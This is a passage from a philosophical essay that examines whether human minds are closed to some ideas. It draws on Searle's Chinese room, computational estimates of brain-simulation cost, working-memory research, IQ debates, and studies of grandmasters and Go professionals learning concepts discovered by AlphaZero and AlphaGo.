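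The computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) takes the other side in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. He calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr. Jekyll, after the two characters who share a body in Robert Louis Stevenson's story. McCarthy thinks Dr. Jekyll could understand Chinese if certain other conditions for understanding were met, but he says everyone will agree that Mr. Hyde doesn't.

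Searle and McCarthy agree that a person can run a program without understanding its subject, and a believer in closure needs only that point. If a person ran the program of an alien that understood consciousness, McCarthy would allow that there might be some understanding of consciousness in the room, and Searle would insist that there was none, but both would accept that the person need not have any. Searle's broader conclusion would be even worse for the four-step argument, because an alien's understanding would then require more than a program, and the second step would be false.

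The room might still be useful to the man inside. Suppose the program simulates an alien that also speaks English. The man could write down a question, work through the rules, and read the alien's reply. He might learn a great deal this way. But if his mind were closed to the theory, producing the alien's explanation by following the rules wouldn't help him understand it.

### Simulating one second of thought by hand

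Searle's example relies on our judgement about a man who memorises an enormous set of rules. It is hard to picture what he would be doing, but a rough calculation helps.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he says 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Copying every detail of a brain might take many more.

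Suppose that 10^15 operations are enough for one second of thought, and that a clerk with a pencil can do one operation per second. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the clerk would need

10^15 / (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^7 years,

or about 32 million years without a break. If the true number of operations were a hundred times smaller or larger, the work would take about 300,000 years or 3 billion.

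Suppose this is the second in which a mathematician first sees why the square root of two cannot be a fraction. The clerk multiplies two numbers, writes the result in the place given in the instructions, and goes on to the next line. The clerk cannot tell from the work that it has anything to do with square roots. If the mathematician had been thinking about lunch instead, the clerk would have done the same kind of arithmetic with different numbers.

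The work would take one clerk 32 million years, but a relay of 800,000 clerks could do it if each worked for forty years. Each would complete a little over a millionth of a second of the thought. It would be very odd to say that any of them had understood the proof, and a single immortal clerk would only be doing the same work that they did together.

Extra speed wouldn't change this. A clerk who worked 10^15 times faster would finish in a second, but would still only have done arithmetic. So better hardware, the usual remedy for a slow mind, would speed up the simulation without giving the clerk the mathematician's idea.

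The mathematician's neurons don't understand the proof either, but she does. The difference seems to be that the process in her brain is her own thinking, whereas the clerk carries out the steps as a job. Similarly, Deutsch says that running a human mind in an ape's brain would create a person there, and he doesn't suggest that the ape would learn physics. By the same reasoning, a human brain that ran an alien's program in place of its own would contain an alien. The alien might understand consciousness, but that wouldn't be evidence that humans can.

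### Studying a program instead of running it

Deutsch can accept all of this, because he thinks the ability to explain depends on the software a computer runs. Alanf, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, points out that Deutsch would hardly have mentioned possible levels of universality below the universal explainer if he thought every universal computer was already a universal explainer.

The hardware argument is meant to rule out one possible source of closure, and alanf asks what else could cause it. If people learn to write artificial minds, he argues, they will be able to simulate them, and then neither memory nor processor speed will limit human understanding. If people never learn to write them, he says, such minds won't exist.

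This assumes that nobody can make a mind without knowing how it works. Evolution produced human minds long before anyone could write one, and it could have produced alien minds too. People might also build a machine that learns, and understand how it learns without understanding what it has learned. So a mind could exist, and even run on a computer people built, without those people understanding its thoughts.

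Deutsch has a better answer to the example of the clerk, which is that people don't have to follow instructions blindly. They can study a program and work out why it does what it does. Euclid's method for finding the largest whole number that divides two others is a simple case. To apply it to 1,071 and 462, a clerk divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats:

- 1,071 = 2 × 462 + 147
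- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last remainder before zero, 21, is the answer. A clerk could do these divisions for years without knowing why the method works. It works because any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide 147, which is what is left after taking 462 away from 1,071 twice. Conversely, any number that divides both 462 and 147 must also divide 1,071. So each line has the same common divisors as the line before, while the numbers get smaller. Anyone who sees this understands the method for every pair of numbers, including pairs too large for them to work through.

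The man in the Chinese room could also study his rules. He might notice that some symbols always combine the way numbers do in addition, and guess that they are numbers. This would be a start on learning Chinese, but working out which squiggle meant "hamburger" from the rules alone would be much harder.

Study is less certain to work for an alien's program. The explanation of Euclid's method uses only ideas that a schoolchild has. If the alien's program had a similar explanation, a person might find it by experimenting, such as by changing a number and seeing what the simulated alien then said. But the explanation might require a concept that people cannot form, as McGinn thinks is true of consciousness. To him, a complete record of the program running would be another physical description of a brain, and he argues that looking at brains won't give us the concept we need.

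Deutsch can therefore avoid the mistake in the fourth step by saying that people can study programs, but this reply relies on the ability to explain, which his argument about software has to establish.

### How much a faster mind gains

Deutsch and his critics also need to consider how much computation a thought would take. As we saw with Vinge's faster mind, extra speed helps very little with an exhaustive search.

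Suppose a problem can be solved only by trying every string of *n* binary symbols, so the search takes 2^*n* steps. One searcher checks a billion strings per second, and another is a thousand times faster.

| Length of string | Time at a billion per second | Time at a trillion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 minutes | 1 second |
| 50 | 13 days | 19 minutes |
| 60 | 37 years | 13 days |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 40 billion years |

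In 13 days, the slower searcher can handle strings of 50 symbols and the faster one strings of 60. Since 2^10 is 1,024, a thousandfold increase in speed adds only about ten symbols, whatever the starting length.

The slower searcher would have to become about 10^286 times faster to search for a proof of 1,000 symbols this way within 13 days. No improvement in hardware will give people or aliens that speedup.

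These numbers count against a practical reading of Deutsch's claim that people could understand something given enough time and memory, because "enough" might mean far more than the universe will ever provide. They also count against the idea that a superior mind would be a much faster human one. Such a mind would have a huge lead on many ordinary tasks, but it would soon face exhaustive searches that it couldn't finish either.

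A superior mind might instead have a method that avoids the search. Aaronson explains that whether a problem has an efficient method, in the theorists' sense, doesn't depend on most details of the machine. So a person who followed the instructions of an alien's efficient method would usually be efficient too, though slower. The main known exception is that quantum computers can efficiently solve some problems for which nobody knows an efficient method on an ordinary computer. People can build quantum computers too, so this gives the alien no permanent advantage.

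"Efficient" here is meant in the complexity theorist's sense, which ignores constant factors. A clerk who simulates a brain by hand is slower than the brain by a factor of 10^15, however large the problem is. The theory shows that there is no exponential gap between the alien and a person with the alien's instructions, but it doesn't guarantee that the person would finish in time for the answer to matter to them.

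The comparison changes if the superior mind is better at guessing where to look. Suppose each step of a proof allows ten possible moves, and a mathematician can examine a billion sequences of moves. She can look nine steps ahead, because 10^9 is a billion. If she worked a thousand times faster, she could look twelve steps ahead. But if she worked at her old speed and could tell which two of the ten moves were promising, she could look about thirty steps ahead, because 2^30 is roughly a billion.

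Real mathematicians must do something like this, since they find long proofs without trying every string of symbols. A mind with much better judgement could therefore find things that neither we nor a faster version of us would ever find. Complexity theory does not rule out this substantial part of the idea of a superior mind. Deutsch could say that good judgement is a kind of knowledge, and that people can acquire it. They can to some extent, since students learn which approaches are worth trying. But nobody has shown that a person could learn every kind of judgement that a mind could have.

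Even then, the superior mind would be ahead in discovering ideas, but people might still be able to grasp them. A person could check a proof of 1,000 symbols in an afternoon, though they might still miss the idea behind it.

Since P versus NP is unsolved, everyone might also be able to avoid the search. Aaronson quotes Gödel's remark that a fast enough method for finding proofs would let machines take over the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. If such a method exists, people could use it once somebody wrote it down. They would then know the answers to many more questions, but might not understand the reasons for them.

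### Whether a finite brain can be universal

The argument so far has granted that people can run any program, but some critics deny this. A universal machine needs unlimited memory, and brains have limited memory. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a blog post critical of Deutsch, objects that no physical system has the idealised universality that his argument requires. Some of a brain's structure is also fixed from the start, and nobody can wipe a brain and load new software as they can with a laptop.

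The point about memory is correct if it means a brain on its own. Like the machine without a stack, a brain without paper would eventually lose count of a long run of As. But Turing's machine has used only a finite length of tape at any point, so one can start with a short tape and attach more whenever the machine reaches the end. People can do the same with paper. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

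Some programs may need more paper than we could make from all the matter within reach. But an alien would run out of material as well, so this gives no reason to think another mind could run programs that we cannot.

A fixed structure does not prevent a machine or a person from running programs either. The rules built into Turing's universal machine never change, because the instructions for each new job are on its tape, and a person can read instructions from paper in the same way. So the objection that people are hardwired fails if it is about computation. A different objection, closer to McGinn's, is that hardwiring limits which concepts people can form. The ability to follow written instructions, however long, does not answer that objection.

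Defending human universality by appealing to paper raises a problem, however. The man in Searle's room uses paper the same way. The more of a program that stays on the page, the more the person running it resembles him, and the less reason there is to say that the person understands what the program does. To grasp an explanation on paper, a person has to take it in, and working memory limits how much anyone can take in at once.

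Deutsch could avoid this problem by putting the added memory inside the person's head, so that they could recall a stored fact as easily as their own name. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* replies that radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence, so it would not preserve the universality of human intelligence. This objection seems too strong if the only change is a better memory. People's memories already differ, and we don't think that those with good memories have a different kind of mind. The objection is more convincing if the added part also does some of the thinking, because that part might then be what understands.

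### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had a similar disagreement in late 2025. LeCun denies that human intelligence is general, and Hassabis says that it is. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, sets out his side and quotes and replies to Hassabis's objection.

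Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, and that humans seem general only because we judge generality by human standards. Walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, but chess has proved much easier than walking for computers. They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess for a human but bad compared with the best computers.

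Hassabis and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to Goldfeder and colleagues, who take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis claims that the brain is general "in the Turing Machine sense", so it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

The paper denies that humans have either ability. It says that the brain is probably not even approximately a universal computer, and that it wouldn't matter much if it were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

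They are right about the fraction. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* binary symbols, so there are 2^(2^*n*) ways to assign a yes or a no to every string. When *n* is 10, this is 2^1,024, or about 10^308. When *n* is 300, listing just one of these assignments would take about 10^90 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

But almost all of these assignments have no pattern, so the only way to state one is to list its answers. No alien could store a list of 10^90 answers either, and since there is nothing in the list to explain, a person who can't learn it has not failed to understand anything. The huge number of possible problems therefore shows that humans are limited, but not that any explanation is beyond them. Counting functions doesn't tell us how many of the problems that *do* have an explanation are within human reach, which would be more relevant.

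The paper also appeals to Wolpert and Macready's (1997) "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best on every problem. Deutsch's view requires only that people can eventually solve any problem, not that they are the best at solving it, and a slow method that can be improved might be enough.

Goldfeder and colleagues say that people feel their intelligence is general because they can't perceive its blind spots. Their examples are things people know about, such as chess and animal echolocation. Scientists can explain echolocation without being able to do it well, and people wrote the chess programs that beat Magnus Carlsen. These are limits on unaided performance, while Deutsch's claim is about explanations.

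Hassabis's objection also has a gap. "Learning anything computable" could mean learning to produce the right outputs or understanding why they are right, and Turing universality supports only the first. A beginner with a strong chess program's instructions, plenty of paper and no time limit could beat Carlsen by following the instructions by hand, and might still have no idea why any of the moves were good.

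## Whether limits of memory and differences between people close off ideas

Working memory limits how much of an explanation a person can take in at once, so some ideas might be too big for human minds. Deutsch thinks people could overcome this limit by adding memory, but for now they have only their brains and what they can write down or store in a machine.

### How many variables people can relate at once

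Young adults can hold only three to five meaningful items in a central memory store, according to *The Magical Mystery Four*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. The Australian psychologist Graeme Halford studied a related limit, on how many things a person can relate to one another at once. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998), Halford, Wilson and Phillips proposed measuring mental capacity by the complexity of these relations. Halford and three other colleagues tested the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005).

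They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, people might prefer fresh cake to frozen cake, and this preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. If icing changes how much stronger the preference is for carrot cake, the interaction involves three variables, and so on. Nobody can understand a three-way interaction by looking at only two of the variables.

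The researchers recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting such data. Each problem showed a bar graph of invented results on an everyday topic, and participants had to choose the wording that described it correctly. Every variable had two values, so each extra variable doubled the number of combinations. To test complexity rather than the amount of information, the researchers compared a pair of two-way interactions with a single three-way interaction, using eight bars for each.

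Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones. With five-way interactions, they did no better than chance. Halford and his colleagues concluded that four related variables are about the most a person can process. According to a news release from the University of Queensland (2005), participants also became less confident as the problems grew more complex, so they had some sense that they were losing track.

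This was a small study of one kind of task, but the participants were experienced, so lack of practice probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers chose problems that are hard to break into smaller ones. Their result therefore shows how much people can relate at once, but is weaker evidence of what they can understand when they are free to divide a problem up.

### Naming the parts

The limit applies to the number of items, and an item can contain a great deal. People can therefore get round it by chunking, which means treating a group of things as a single item. Someone trying to remember the digits 106614921914 has twelve items to hold, but only three if they recognise the dates 1066, 1492 and 1914.

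Chunking also works on interactions. Suppose that people rate some cakes out of ten:

| Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chocolate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain carrot | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Iced chocolate | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Iced carrot | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The last column replaces each pair of ratings with one number. The "carrot boost" is the amount by which the preference for fresh cake rises when the cake is carrot instead of chocolate. It is 2 for plain cakes and 5 for iced ones, so icing increases the carrot boost by 3, which is the three-way interaction.

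We can call this increase of 3 the "icing effect". If these cakes were home-made, we could work out the icing effect for shop-bought cakes too and see how much smaller it is. Then we could ask whether that gap is the same for children as for adults. That question is about a five-way interaction, like the ones on which Halford's participants did no better than chance. It involves 32 ratings, but a person with a pencil can answer it with 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 subtractions, comparing only two numbers at a time.

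The person doing this is in a better position than Searle's man in the room, who doesn't know what his symbols mean. This person knows what "carrot boost" stands for and can unpack it whenever they like. They can also say what the result means and predict how a change in one of the ratings would affect it, even though they cannot see all 32 ratings together.

Much of science depends on names that let people treat a complex idea as a single chunk. Speed is how fast position changes, and acceleration is how fast speed changes. A student who is used to both ideas only has to keep force, mass and acceleration in mind to follow Newton's second law. Written notation also helps, because it keeps the other chunks on the page while the student thinks about one of them.

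### Ideas that would not come apart

A chunk leaves out details. For example, we can't recover the ratings 9 and 3 from the number 6 in the table's last row. Chunking works when the rest of the idea depends only on the summary, so we can forget the details.

The number of interacting variables does not determine whether a person with limited memory can understand something. Imagine a lamp with ten switches, where flipping any switch turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. Knowing the positions of nine switches is not enough to predict whether the lamp is lit, even slightly better than chance. Yet anyone can understand the lamp, because they can go through the switches one at a time and remember only whether the number flipped so far is odd or even.

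Now suppose someone wires the lamp at random, so that there is no pattern to which of the 1,024 switch settings turn it on. The first five switches have 32 settings, and almost certainly no two of them have the same effect on what the other five do. A person therefore has to remember exactly how each of the first five is set, because no summary would be enough. The lamp's behavior can't be broken into simpler pieces, but since it has no pattern, there is also nothing to explain.

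An idea closed to us because of its size would have a real explanation, as the first lamp does, but as with the second lamp, there would be no useful way to summarise any part of it. Suppose a theory has twenty concepts, and each makes sense only in the light of the other nineteen. People can sometimes learn interlocking ideas by starting with a rough version of each and then refining each in turn. Economics students do this with prices, wages and interest rates, which all affect one another. The method works because a rough idea of one part helps with the next. If a rough idea gave no help until all twenty concepts were in place, a person who could relate only four things at once could not begin to learn the theory.

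Nobody has found a theory that cannot be divided into parts small enough for people to manage, and it is hard to see how anyone with a human memory could recognise one. Nor has anyone proved that every explanation can be divided this way. The success of chunking is good evidence that many ideas that look too large for human memory are not. It is weaker evidence about all possible ideas, because people can only have learned theories that they could divide up.

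A mind with a much larger working memory would have a clearer advantage in discovering ideas. It might see at once which parts of a mass of data were worth naming, whereas people might try the wrong groupings for centuries. Once it told us which parts to name, we might be able to follow. Neither chunking nor more memory would help in McGinn's case, though, since he suspects that the missing theory of consciousness is simple.

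### Literacy and the ability to learn

If humans can understand anything that can be understood, then people who find learning difficult should be able to as well. Patel pressed Deutsch on this on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were in the lowest group on the National Adult Literacy Survey and could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing or create the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, an early quantum algorithm that Deutsch helped invent.

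The right test is whether these people could understand the algorithm, not whether they could create it. Most physics professors can understand it but would not have invented it. Patel's question about explaining quantum computing is therefore the important one, and Deutsch answered that these people could learn it.

Deutsch accepts that some people have brain damage so severe that they cannot do even what an ape can, and that they would need repairs to their hardware. But he said that if 24 per cent of people cannot read a driving licence, the cause is "definitely" software. He added that wanting to learn may not be enough, because a person's existing ideas may not have prepared them for the new ones. He said that someone who thinks mainly in terms of pride, manliness and fear would have to learn much of the culture of modern science before they could learn quantum computing. He thinks adults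 who cannot read a licence are in a similar position. Some of his own relatives had to migrate to a very different place and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

Patel asked why people would choose to do badly on tests and take worse-paid jobs if they were capable of more. Deutsch replied that calling some jobs "cognitively demanding" assumes what Patel was trying to prove. In a society where most good jobs required Mandarin, Brett Hall would be limited to jobs that didn't, and people might mistakenly conclude that something was wrong with his brain. Patel pointed out that literacy correlates with having jobs such as programming. Deutsch said we should expect this because employers build workplaces around the skills that educated people already have. A company with 5,000 doors could label each in a different language, but it uses one that its staff can read.

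Deutsch is probably right that most of these adults could learn to read a licence. A few centuries ago most people could not read, and schools changed that without changing anyone's brain hardware. A low score can also come from poor eyesight or from being new to English. But the number of people affected does not prove that the cause is software. Short sight is also common, and its cause is physical. And the fact that schools taught most people to read doesn't show that everyone could learn quantum computing.

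### Twins and brain size

Patel's other evidence concerns IQ. He said that the scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of 0.8, about the same as one person's scores on two different days. A correlation of 0 would mean that one twin's score was no help in predicting the other's, and 1 would mean that it predicted it perfectly. He also said that skull size has a correlation of 0.3 with IQ. He quoted these figures in conversation, so they are best treated as approximate.

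Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.8, the separated twins would differ by about 8 points on average, compared with about 17 for two strangers. A correlation of 0.3 between skull size and IQ would mean that differences in skull size account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in IQ, since 0.3 squared is 0.09.

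Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere, even between things as unrelated as an actor's films and outbreaks of bird flu. He also suggested that the real cause of high IQ might be something nobody has measured, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. If adults respond to something about a child's appearance, they might treat identical twins alike even in different homes. Patel objected that parents would have to respond reliably to a trait that researchers have not identified. Deutsch said that parents could do this without being aware of it, and that they might list ten traits that affect how they treat their children and miss a thousand others.

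The point about coincidences is a fair warning about a single weak correlation, but it is a poor answer to the evidence from twins, because a coincidence would not keep turning up across different methods and traits. When Walker asked Deutsch and Pinker about the same subject, Pinker explained that researchers estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, adopted siblings with biological ones, and people's DNA with their traits, and by studying twins who grow up apart. These methods have different weaknesses, and he said that they show some genetic influence on almost every psychological trait that researchers can measure.

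The suggestion about appearance could be right, and Pinker agreed that genes could act through the way a person looks. It can also be tested, because if appearance is what matters, unrelated people who look very alike should have similar IQs. But as long as Deutsch doesn't specify which treatment is crucial, he can fit his account to almost any result, which is the fault he finds in bad explanations. He did admit that the software theory, like the hardware theory, so far offers no explanation beyond saying that it might be true.

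His stronger reply is that software can be genetic too. A person may be born with certain ideas or tendencies and later change them. Bruce Nielson, who hosts the podcast *The Theory of Anything* and is broadly sympathetic to Deutsch, lists several ways genes could affect people's thinking without limiting what they can understand, such as by influencing what they pay attention to and what gives them pleasure. Separated twins who both enjoy puzzles might practise them throughout childhood and get similar scores. Pinker made a similar point about clever children, who may choose to spend more time in libraries. On this account, genes strongly affect IQ but do not make any idea impossible to understand.

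### Slower learning and inability to learn

In *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, Patel argues that the universal explainers hypothesis is incorrect. Nielson describes the essay as defending IQ theory against the charge that Deutsch's view has refuted it. He contrasts the essay with Brett Hall's claim that people all have an equal capacity to learn and differ only in how interested they are in the knowledge their society values.

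Nielson asks whether an experiment showing that some people gain knowledge faster than others would refute Deutsch. It would not, because he has always allowed that minds can differ in speed and memory. It would count against Hall if a capacity to learn includes speed. In *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a blogger who admires much of Deutsch's work makes the related complaint that we don't think the village idiot just needs more time to make Einstein's discovery. That seems right, but it is less obvious that the village idiot couldn't understand relativity after years of patient teaching.

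If people forget, a difference in how fast they learn can become a difference in what they can learn. Suppose two students each forget 1 per cent of what they know every week, and one learns ten new concepts a week while the other learns one. The slower student's knowledge stops growing at 100 concepts, because by then they forget one a week. The faster student's limit is 1,000. If a theory requires knowing 500 concepts at once, the faster student reaches that number in about 70 weeks and the slower one never does, even though the slower student could learn any one of the concepts.

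Deutsch can answer that the slower student needs only a better memory. Notes would help, and so would grouping concepts into chunks, which leaves fewer to remember. But the two students have the same kind of mind, and without help the slower one will never understand something that the other will.

The evidence from literacy, twins and brain size cannot show how often this happens. The literacy survey measured what adults could do when they took it. An IQ score compares a person's test performance with other people's, and twin studies measure where the differences between scores come from. Everyone in a class could learn to read even if genes explained all the differences in how quickly they learned. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes the behavioural geneticist Robert Plomin as saying that genetics explains "what is", not "what can be".

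To find evidence of inability, researchers would have to teach a difficult theory to people with a wide range of test scores, giving them good teachers, written notes and years to learn it. If some people kept getting stuck at the same point however the teachers explained it, that would suggest a limit on what they can understand, not just on how fast they learn. If everyone kept improving, even at different speeds, that would support Deutsch's view, though it could not prove that they would improve forever.

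The clearest cases of inability are people with severe intellectual disabilities. Nielson thinks these cases, along with insanity and dreams, prove that a person can reason to some degree without being a universal explainer. Deutsch could say that such people have the full ability to explain but lack the memory to use it. But if Nielson is right, some minds fall between those that can explain nothing and those that can explain everything, and Deutsch needs a reason to think that the mind of a person with an undamaged brain is not one of them.

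### Whether an augmented mind is still human

Patel told Deutsch that he doubted people could expand their memory and speed as easily as Deutsch assumes. But suppose they can. A physicist has spent years on the theory with twenty interlocking concepts without understanding it. Surgeons give her an implant that lets her relate twenty things at once instead of four, and within a week the theory makes sense to her. Does this count as a human understanding it?

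The physicist remembers her life before the operation and is pleased to have finally solved her problem, so it is natural to say that she is the same person. But that doesn't settle whether human minds were closed to the theory, because the same person can gain abilities she once lacked. A five-year-old who cannot follow calculus may grow up to teach it. McGinn's claim is about types of mind, so he could agree that the physicist is the same person and say that she now has a different type of mind.

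If colleagues without implants can learn the theory from her, given enough time and paper, the implant only saved her time. If they never can, it gave her access to something that was closed to them.

Suppose that they never can. If we still count her as human, Deutsch's thesis still holds, but "human" now includes people with any hardware that might be added. McGinn need not disagree with a thesis that broad. If we instead count her as a successor to humans, Deutsch's thesis is false of people as they are, because there would be a true explanation that they could not grasp, although they could build a mind that did. Her mind would also be an example of Vinge's strong superhumanity, though the only change was a larger working memory.

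Deutsch's best option is to say that a mind's type depends on its program, so an implant that only adds memory would not change the physicist's type of mind. A shortage of memory could then never be evidence against his thesis, though the missing source of concepts that McGinn describes could be.

This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but the line may be hard to find in a brain. An engineer can add memory to a laptop without changing its program. Halford measured a limit on how many things a person can relate at once, and relating things is a large part of thinking. An implant that raised the limit from four to twenty might have to change how the physicist thinks as well as how much she can remember.

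## Whether people can follow what machines discover

No implant yet lets a person relate twenty things at once, but people have built machines that outperform them at chess, Go and some kinds of mathematics. If one of these machines finds an idea that no person had found, people can try to learn it, which is the closest we can come to testing whether they could understand a better theory brought by an alien.

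If people can be taught an idea that a machine discovered, they were not closed to it, even though they had failed to discover it themselves. Deutsch would expect this result, and McGinn could accept it, because he thinks people are closed only to particular subjects.

A failed lesson is harder to interpret. The explanation may have been poor, the students may have needed more time, or there may have been no explanation to give. A chess program can search a huge number of positions and find that one move wins and another loses, and sometimes no explanation of the difference is much shorter than the search itself. In that case, a player who can't see why the move wins is looking for a pattern that doesn't exist. Failure to learn is evidence of cognitive closure only if there was something to learn, and it is much better evidence if another kind of mind learned it.

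### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the internal activity of AlphaZero's neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts unfamiliar to humans and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

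The network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers, and one of the layers the researchers studied produces 16,384 of them. AlphaZero explores many continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with worse ones it had explored. They then searched for a weighting of these numbers that gave positions in the chosen continuation a higher total than positions in the worse ones, while using as few of the numbers as possible. If the plan was to make the pieces more active, for example, the total might rise with their activity. When the plan was to avoid something, the researchers looked for a lower total instead. They treated each such weighting as a candidate concept.

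Many of the candidates were already familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program less than 20 per cent of the time in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

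Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
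|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how far chance might have moved that average. But an average gain of that size with that mix of results implies a standard error of at least 0.3, unless the researchers calculated it differently. The average would then be less than three standard errors above zero instead of about seven, so the improvement is probably real but much less certain than the paper suggests.

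The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Schut and colleagues note that the lessons may just have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think players this experienced would be less prone to that. They describe no control for the grandmasters like the one they ran for the student network, which learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from examples of a concept.

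In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop further forward, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour drew the pawn forward and weakened the defences around Black's king, although it looks like a waste of time. White could therefore later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would have lost.

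A good player can follow that reasoning once somebody points it out. But the reasoning explains only one plan, and the concept is supposed to be what this plan shares with others. Schut and colleagues admit that what the plans share is not clear even to them. The grandmaster who studied the concept still improved from none out of four to two out of four. He may have learned to recognise something that nobody has been able to state, which would improve his judgement but would not yet be an explanation in Deutsch's sense.

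According to the abstract, the results suggest that the concepts are "at the frontier of human understanding". The results don't show how much lies beyond it, because the researchers had discarded every concept that their student network could not learn from examples. The five concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve are more relevant to closure. A network had learned those, so there was something to learn, and a human champion apparently hadn't learned it. But the champion had studied only four examples, whereas the network went through its examples up to fifty times, and a score out of four can easily fall by one through bad luck. If champions kept failing on the same concepts after months of study, that would be some evidence for a limit.

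### Human Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game became famous. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose that move. Strong Go programs became publicly available the next year, and professionals began to train with them.

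*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a later program, KataGo, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's best move. If the best move gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gave 52, the move scored 97 out of 100. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier.

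Players may have improved partly by memorising the program's moves, which wouldn't show that they understood them, but memorisation can't easily explain all of the improvement. Shin and colleagues found that players also improved on the moves that differed from KataGo's choice, which were about 60 per cent of the total. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also got better. So did players' replies when an opponent had just departed from the program's line.

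These results concern programs that only played Go, and the data end in 2021. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether the programs caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports a causal link. Korean players doing army service had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while their peers did. The article also reports that the gain in quality levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players gained much more than older ones. The plateau might mean that people had reached a limit, or that they had learned what was easy to learn from a program that gives moves and probabilities but no reasons.

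Later work makes the change look less dramatic. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed more than 118,000 games going back to 1600 and found that AI had caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in opening moves. This is compatible with the earlier result, because players could improve their later moves without changing their first few. Some of what players take from machines also looks like copying. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that chess players' openings became less varied as a group when the players had more experience of AI analysis.

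*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison for closure. It measures how strongly the unsettled areas of a board depend on one another. The higher the measure, the less players can deal with each fight separately, because a stone in one corner may change the outcome of several fights elsewhere. In professional games the measure was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high. The rise began before AlphaGo, at about the time earlier, weaker programs were improving.

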